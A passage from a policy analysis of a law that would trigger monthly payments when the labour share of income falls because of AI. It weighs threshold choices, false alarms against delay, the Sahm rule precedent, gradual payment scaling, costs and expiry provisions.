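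3. The share has to stay below the threshold for two quarters in a row, and the government then has three months to send the first payment.
4. Each further point of decline adds $50 a month for everyone aged 16 and over.
5. Payments stop once the share has been back above the threshold for a year, and the whole law expires after six years unless Congress renews it.

The threshold has to balance false alarms against late starts. Suppose ordinary swings in the labour share are normally distributed and independent from year to year, and push it down by a point or more in about one year in six. Suppose also that in the extreme scenario the share falls in proportion to the work AI takes over.

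| Threshold | Chance of a false alarm within four years | First payment in the extreme scenario | Fall in the labour share by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 50% | February 2028 | 3.5 points |
| 2 points | 9% | August 2028 | 5 points |
| 4 points | Under 0.1% | February 2029 | 8 points |

A rule triggered by a one-point fall from the end of 2025 would have taken effect by the second quarter of 2026, though nobody knows how much of that fall AI caused. The four-point rule almost never triggers by mistake, but it pays nothing before 2030 in the substantial scenario.

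Such mistakes also happen with real triggers. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending out payments when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous 12 months. The rule fitted past American recessions very well, but the threshold was crossed in summer 2024 and no recession followed.

Requiring a second indicator, such as how long displaced workers search for a job, reduces false alarms but causes more delay. If each indicator had a 9% chance of a false alarm and the two were independent, both would give false alarms together less than 1% of the time. If either one could start the payments, the chance of starting them by mistake would be 17%. In practice, a recession could set off both at once.

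Making the payment grow gradually matters more than finding the perfect threshold. If the labour share fell by 2.5 points for reasons unrelated to AI, the scheme would pay $25 a month and cost about 0.25% of GDP a year. A rule that started paying a full $1,000 a month at two points would cost about 10% of GDP in the same case. A later revision of 0.1 points to the official figures, like the one for the second quarter of 2026, would change the gradual payment by $5 a month but could switch the fixed one on or off. Marinescu's dividend has the same advantage because it starts small and can expand.

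In the extreme scenario, where the labour share falls by almost 15 percentage points, the gradual payment would reach about $640 a month by 2030 and cost 6.5% of today's GDP. Unless the law also raised a tax on the same schedule, Congress would have to find the money after the payments had begun.

Labour's share can also fall while most people's pay is rising, as it does in the substantial scenario, and no choice of threshold fixes this. It is therefore a better signal for changing taxes than for paying benefits, and a government might use it for the tax and base the payments on employment and wages. The expiry date forces Congress to reconsider whether the rule measures the right thing. It also lets opponents end the scheme by doing nothing, possibly in the middle of a crisis, so if payments are under way, the law should stay in force until Congress votes to end it.
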